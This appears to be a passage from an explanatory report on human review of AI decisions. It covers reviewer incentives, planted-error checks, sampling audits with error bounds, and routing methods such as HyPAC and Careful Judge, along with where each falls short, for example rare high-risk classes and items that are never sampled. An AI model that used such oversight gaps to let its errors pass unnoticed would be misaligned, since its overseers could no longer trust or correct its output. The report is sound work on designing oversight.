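A reviewer who copies the AI's answer will usually be right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend a result by Bastani and Cachon to show why paying for accuracy does not solve this. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, and q(e) the chance that a reviewer who makes effort e catches the error. The final answer is right with probability

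1 − p(1 − q(e)).

When p is small, effort barely changes this number, so it barely changes the reviewer's pay.

In the simple case where q(e) = e and effort costs the reviewer e²/2, a reviewer who earns R for each correct answer does best by choosing e = Rp. To get half of the AI's errors caught, the office needs Rp = 0.5, which means a reward of 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. In the second case, the office pays almost 50 per item for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero under any rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for overall accuracy and random spot checks of ordinary items.

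Their remedy is to deliberately show a wrong AI answer on a random fraction ρ of items for which the office knows the right one, and to pay the reviewer a bonus B for each planted error corrected. In the same simple case, the reviewer chooses effort e = ρB, which no longer depends on p. With 5% planted items and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5, and the average bonus is only 0.25 per item however good the AI becomes.

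Planted items take up part of the review budget. If five of the office's 100 checks are plants, experts see only 95 real claims, so a catch rate of 70% must rise to nearly 74% just to correct as many real errors as before. The plants must also look like the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers can save their effort for the items that look planted. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that people have already corrected. Their theorems apply to reviewers who respond only to pay and the effort involved, but salaried doctors or caseworkers presumably have other reasons to be careful.

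Evans and colleagues showed that planting cases can work in practice, since none of the radiologists reported recognising one. They suggest using the method routinely to measure how much readers miss. Fifty planted cancers are enough for a rough estimate, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way on the 30% miss rate.

Raising prevalence enough to keep reviewers alert takes far more planted targets. Chen and Howe tried replacing the second reader with them. Each participant saw half as many test images, and planted targets filled the freed places, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Although the participants were not radiologists, Chen and Howe advised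 against a clinical trial. A few planted targets with a worthwhile bonus may improve effort, but filling two-fifths of the queue with them looks like a poor use of scarce reviews.

### From mammograms to language models

The low-prevalence effect has appeared in luggage screening and cervical-cancer tests as well as mammography, so it probably affects people who check text too, though the size of the effect there is unknown. Breast-cancer screening is an extreme case. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, whereas one in five or even one in two answers may be wrong in a queue of doubtful model answers. The effect should matter more under direct routing, where experts might read hundreds of correct high-stakes answers between errors.

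Reviewers of text also look for more than one kind of error. Chen and Howe describe laboratory work in which planting extra targets helped people find a rare target only when both belonged to the same category. Frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. By analogy, planting wrong figures in an AI's reports might keep reviewers alert to wrong figures without helping them notice a missing exception or an invented source.

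Over-reliance could well be worse with text than with images. A radiologist can judge the image before seeing the software's output, as in PRAIM, but someone who checks a model's draft usually reads its conclusion first, along with a fluent argument for it. Reviewers would avoid this by reaching their own conclusion first, but that could take as long as doing the work without the model, so the budget would cover fewer reviews.

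There have been few experiments with language models, and most address a somewhat different question. Sánchez found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors were using the model as an adviser, not checking a queue of its answers. Still, they evidently failed to recognise many of its good answers, and in another trial wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had trained in the use of AI. Reviewers can therefore overlook good answers or accept wrong ones, and the gains in MASAI don't show how often either would happen with a language model's work.

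## Sampling audits of items that passed automatically

The experts' records cover only the claims they open, however careful they are. In the arithmetic example, residual review used all 100 checks on expensive claims and found 20 errors. The other 900 claims could contain anywhere from 0 to 900 errors, so based on the review log alone, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for any partly checked set of answers.

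The office also can't assume that the unopened claims resemble the opened ones. One in five checked claims was wrong, a high rate because the ranking had picked doubtful claims. The same rate would imply 180 errors among the rest, but there were only 50. Planted errors don't reveal the error rate among unopened claims either, since they measure how often reviewers miss an error in a claim they open. To learn about the claims that passed automatically, experts have to open a random sample of them, and those checks come out of the same budget of 100.

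### The rule of three

Suppose an expert checks 50 randomly chosen automatic-pass claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of that result is (1 − ε)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when ε is 5.8%. The office can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n after n checks without an error.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with software that narrows a large collection to a list of candidates, gives the exact sample size:

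n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)),

where δ is the accepted chance of a false assurance, here 5%.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Checks needed, all without an error | Working days at 10 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 2% | 149 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

A 1% bound takes three days of the office's full review budget, or six working weeks at ten checks a day. Those ten checks would correct two errors a day on expensive claims but only 0.2 on automatic-pass claims, 2% of which are wrong, so the office would make about 54 fewer corrections over the six weeks.

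It would also almost certainly fail to establish the bound, because the true rate is 2%. Even with a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of 299 checks without an error is only 22%. If one error turns up, the office needs 473 checks in total, with no second error, to reach the same bound. These figures assume that the error rate stays constant for the whole period.

An office that wants separate bounds for ten classes, with 95% confidence in all of them together, needs 528 error-free checks in each class. It should also sample only the items that passed. To show that errors in the automatic-pass class amount to less than 1% of all claims, it would need 299 error-free checks if it sampled the whole queue, but only 209 if it sampled just the 700 claims in that class.

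### The TensorBound audit

Li, Sha and Chen (2026) faced the same problem in *TensorBound* when they collected reports of "binding failures", bugs in which AI software loses track of which stored data belongs to which value. Two language-model reviews labelled each of 7,509 public records, and a third settled disagreements. This first filter excluded 6,729 records and passed 780. Over several further rounds, the models proposed removing 544 of those 780, and two people checked every proposed removal.

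| Stage | Removals | Checked by people | Wrong removals found | Estimated wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 6,729 | 600, at random | 4 | 45 |
| Later rounds | 544 | 544 | 28 | 28 |

The estimate for the first filter is 6,729 × 4/600 = 44.86 binding failures. It is very uncertain because it rests on only four cases, and the 95% interval is 14 to 111. If the excluded records contained 13 binding failures, a random sample of 600 would include four or more less than 2.5% of the time. If they contained 112, the sample would include four or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

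Every wrong removal is a reversal, since the only choice was to keep or remove a record. The models made about 73 wrong removals, and the full check of the later rounds reversed 28, so the reversal miss rate is 62%, with a range from 33% to 80%. The 28 are review decisions and might include the same report twice. Without the audit, the team would have known only about the errors in the later rounds, in which people saw every removal. The first filter was wrong less often than the later rounds, 0.7% of the time compared with 5.1%, but it removed twelve times as many records.

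A low error rate in a large class can therefore hide a high miss rate. Li and colleagues decided in advance that the filter would pass if the audit found at least 95% of its exclusions correct, and it passed easily. But a filter with exactly 95% of its exclusions correct would also have passed, while excluding 336 binding failures, more than the 264 reports the study finally kept. An office should set its audit target as a number of missed errors or a miss rate, rather than a percentage of passed items.

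The sample came in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one binding failures. If the team had stopped after the first batch, it would have found no failures, although by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 100 missed failures.

The two reviewers initially disagreed on eight of the 600 records, twice the number of errors in the final count. When errors are this rare, small mistakes by reviewers can distort the result. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for them. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers recognise, and a the share of correct decisions that they wrongly call errors. The audit then reports, on average,

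se + a(1 − e).

If the true error rate e is 0.7%, reviewers who catch every error but wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions would report a rate of about 1.7%, while reviewers who miss 30% of the errors but never fault a correct decision would report about 0.5%. Auditing a larger sample would not correct either of these biases.

### Stratified samples

The office can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the passed claims into groups, or strata, and sampling each at random. Suppose the 700 automatic-pass claims consist of 600 with high confidence scores, of which six are wrong, and 100 with lower scores, of which eight are wrong. If experts check 50 from each group, they should find an average of 4.5 errors in 100 checks. The error rate is not 4.5%, however, because the sample contains too many low-scoring claims. Weighting each group by its size gives

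(600/700) × 1% + (100/700) × 8% = 2%.

The confidence scores do not have to be calibrated for this to work, because they only define the groups. Bad scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Neyman allocation gives each group a number of checks proportional to its size times √(e(1 − e)), where e is its error rate. Larger groups and those with error rates closer to 50% therefore get more checks. Here, it would split 100 checks into 69 and 31, and the estimate would be as precise as one from about 127 checks drawn at random from the whole class.

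The office doesn't know the error rates in advance. The two-stage method that Choi and colleagues describe starts with about ten checks per group, estimates the rates from those, and allocates the remaining checks accordingly. It then counts the first checks as known cases and uses only the later ones to estimate errors in the rest of the group. Pooling the two sets would bias the estimate, because the first results determined how many more checks each group received.

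Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which it answered correctly. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each confidence group's sample was proportional to its size, and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation. The error rose to 4.56 when every group received the same number of labels, worse than the roughly 2.8 expected from ignoring the groups. Most answers had high confidence scores, so equal allocation put too many labels in small groups. For an office unsure how to divide its sample, making it proportional to group size is a safe choice.

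### Many machine labels and a few human ones

In prediction-powered estimation, a model labels every item, and human labels on a random sample are used to correct the model's bias. Suppose a second model marks 5% of all 700 passed claims as wrong. In a random sample of 100, it marks 6% as wrong, while an expert finds that 3% are. The model overstates the error rate by three percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for all 700 claims is 5% − 3% = 2%. The expert's labels alone would have given 3%, but the model's labels indicate that the sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious claims than the full set.

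A poor model can make the estimate less precise, so the tuned version multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ:

λ × (model's average on all items) + average of (human label − λ × model's label) in the sample.

At λ = 0, this is an ordinary human sample. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) tested the method on 68 survey tasks with both people's answers and a language model's predictions of them. The best λ ranged from 0 to 0.72, and on 38% of the tasks the model's predictions did not improve the estimate.

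Choi and colleagues found even less benefit from a related method. It uses human labels to estimate how often an AI judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then combines those rates with the judge's overall acceptance rate to estimate the true accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, even under ideal conditions, this would need fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only six of 56 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the method would still have needed four times as many human labels as a random audit. A judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be right when the model it judges is accurate, but its verdicts give little information about which answers are wrong.

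### Moving labels to where the model is least reliable

Ye and colleagues also studied how to divide human labels among many tasks. The best share for each task is proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a label, and A is the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions. If A is 0.09 for one class of claims and 0.01 for another, and importance and cost are equal, the first class should get three labels for every one in the second. If the second class is high-risk and four times as important, the ratio falls to 3:2.

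The adaptive policy updates its estimates of A after each label and assigns the next label to the class where it would most reduce the weighted error, with an allowance for classes that have too few labels so far. Equal allocation had a mean squared error 10–12% above that of an ideal policy that knew every A from the start, and the adaptive policy reduced this gap to 2–6%. The gain depends on how much the model's reliability varies between classes. When all the tasks were about equally hard, equal allocation did nearly as well as the adaptive policy.

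Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, applied the same idea to single items. The aim was to estimate how much private money American universities receive for research, from 121,070 short descriptions of grants on tax forms. Four automated readers gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. People had labelled a sample of 651 descriptions, and Koomullil replayed different ways of choosing which of them to read. The active method chose each description with a probability proportional to

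m√(f(1 − f)),

where m is the amount of money it represents and f is the predicted chance that it concerns research. It resembles ranking by expected harm, except that the choice is random. With 100 human labels, including those used to train the predictor, the typical error was 42% lower than when the chance of selection depended on money alone. The reduction was only 9–36% when Koomullil used one person's labels, or the majority's, instead of the labels agreed after discussion.

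An office needs to select some items at random to measure how many errors it misses. Under pure residual review, it always reads the most doubtful items first, so items at the bottom of the list have no chance of selection, and the office cannot estimate their error rate without further assumptions.

The active method can also produce large errors if the predictor's probabilities are inaccurate. In a replay with an uncalibrated predictor, its typical error at 100 labels was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion when selection depended on money alone. The method rarely picks items the predictor is confident about, so when it picks one and finds an error, that item represents many others in the estimate, which then changes sharply. Choosing half the labels this way and half uniformly at random reduced the error to $1.16 billion. Any adaptive audit should keep a minimum chance of selection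 for every item, however safe it looks.

An audit designed for one kind of harm may be useless for another. Koomullil's human sample favoured descriptions that covered large sums. A rule based on that sample, with a target of keeping the share of money with a wrong label to 20%, could accept automatic labels covering 77% of the unsampled money. The matching rule for the number of wrongly labelled descriptions could accept no labels, because the sample contained too few small grants. A benefits office that samples by payment size would have the same difficulty measuring how many poor families it wrongly refuses.

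Using one reader's labels instead of another's changed the grant total by up to $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, so more labels would not have settled the total.

### HyPAC and Careful Judge

Some methods use human labels to set the cut-offs for automatic release and prove a limit on the errors that follow. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, give the least uncertain items to a fast model, the next group to a slower reasoning model, and the most uncertain to humans. The method sets the two cut-offs between these groups as follows:

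1. Take a random calibration set, and have humans label each item in it with probability p (0.9 in the experiments).
2. For each pair of cut-offs, estimate the final error rate, dividing each observed error by p to make up for the unlabelled items.
3. Add a margin for sampling error to obtain an upper bound.
4. Use the cheapest pair with a bound no higher than the target ε.

The average error rate on new items is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration set. This guarantee requires a valid upper bound, models that do not change, and calibration items drawn independently from the same source as later ones. It also assumes the human labels are correct. The default margin relies on an approximation that holds only for large samples, though the method can use stricter margins.

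The proof also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one, but in Wayfair's router, the reasoning model was less accurate on the images that the router sent to humans.

At ε = α = 5%, HyPAC reduced labelling costs by 78.5% on a set of mathematics problems, with an average error rate of 4.0%. The saving excludes the calibration labels and counts each human label as equal to 32,768 words or word fragments of model output, so it is a poor guide to what a real office would save. HyPAC also fixes the error rate and lets the number of reviews vary, whereas the office can do only a fixed number of reviews. If HyPAC's cut-offs send 200 claims a day to experts who can check 100, the guarantee on the error rate no longer holds.

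*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the model keep learning from reviews. The system compares the model's confidence in a new decision with the confidence recorded for earlier mistakes, which came from versions of the model that had not trained on those items. It weights the earlier items to account for how it selected them for review. If the confidence is too low, a human decides. At every step, the chance that the final decision is wrong is at most ε, provided that the items are independent draws from one unchanging source and the human is always right.

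This chance is an average over possible review histories as well as over items, so a particular system could exceed ε by chance. With a 5% target on videos of workplace hazards, the method sent 21.7% of decisions to humans, compared with 57.1% for a method that never improved the model. The test used benchmark labels in place of human reviewers.

### Average bounds and rare classes

Neither guarantee protects a rare high-risk class. A 5% limit allows 50 errors in 1,000 claims. If 30 of those claims are high-risk, all 30 could be wrong and the office would still be within the limit. In general, if a class makes up a share s of all items, an average bound of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/s within that class, so it doesn't limit the class's error rate when s is below ε.

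Zhang and colleagues measured error separately for six kinds of traffic situation in a driving test. The average error was below the 5% target in all six, but they did not prove that it would be.

Showing that a class of items has a low error rate requires checking items from that class. If 3% of claims are high-risk, 299 randomly chosen claims would include about nine high-risk ones, and nine checks without an error would lower the upper bound on their error rate only to 28%. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that reviews a fixed share of items at random, and proves that the same share of every class is reviewed in the long run. But with a share of 5%, experts would see only 1.5 of the 30 high-risk claims a day, so collecting 299 would take about 200 working days.

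Sampling from the flagger's list is quicker, but it gives no information about the high-risk claims that the flagger missed. The earlier flagger marks 90% of high-risk claims and 5% of the others, so among 1,000 claims it leaves about 925 unmarked, of which three are high-risk. An expert would have to review about 308 unmarked claims to find one of them. Direct routing can control errors on flagged claims by checking all of them, but measuring what the flagger misses takes far more reviews than most offices could spare.

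### Correcting, measuring or improving the flagger

A single check can serve more than one purpose, but the best claim to check depends on the purpose. The numbers below are based on the error rates in the benefits example.

| Purpose | Claim to open | Errors corrected per check | Further benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | The likeliest to be wrong | 0.20 | Training data, mostly about doubtful claims |
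| Measure misses | A random passed claim | 0.02 | An unbiased error rate for the class |
| Improve the flagger | One that the flagger finds hard to classify | Depends on the claim | Fewer false flags or missed high-risk claims |

Auditing is worthwhile only if the results could change what the office does. Suppose the office spends ten checks a day on random passed claims and so gives up 1.8 corrections a day. A rule change then makes the system wrong on 40% of the claims in one group, which has 100 passed claims a day. In ten working days, the audit would find about seven errors instead of the usual two, most of them in that group. The office could then move its other 90 checks there and correct 36 errors a day instead of 18. If the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed for 60 working days, finding it after ten allows 900 more corrections. Auditing gives up that many corrections in 500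 working days, so it is worthwhile if such faults occur more often than about once every two years.

Improving the flagger can make up for lost corrections sooner. Lowering its false-positive rate from 5% to 4% would free about ten checks a day. If those checks had been going to automatic-pass claims, moving them to expensive claims would correct about 1.7 more errors a day. Using 100 checks to label training data would mean about 18 fewer corrections, which the office would make up in roughly ten days if 100 labels were enough to produce the improvement. In the trade-finance system that Tian and colleagues studied, nearly 2,000 corrections hardly improved performance on the rarest categories.

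Careful Judge separates two of these purposes. It sends some items to humans because the current decision is unsafe, and others because their labels should improve the model. It updates the model immediately only with labels from the second group. Labels from the first group wait for the next full recalibration, because the safety cut-off depends on the calibration and using them immediately would make the calculation circular.

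Auditing can even reduce the total number of reviews. In simulations by *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a fraud team can automate decisions only when audits provide enough evidence that doing so is safe. On one dataset, where labels arrived three periods late, the results were:

| Audit rate | Total share reviewed by humans |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
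| 30% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the total workload because the team could automate more decisions. Above 10%, the audits added more work than they saved. On two other datasets, low audit rates produced so little evidence that humans had to review nearly everything, and the workload was lowest at a 20% audit rate. The paired checks in Tao and Jiang's control test were also worth the effort because they prevented a harmful change to the review queue.
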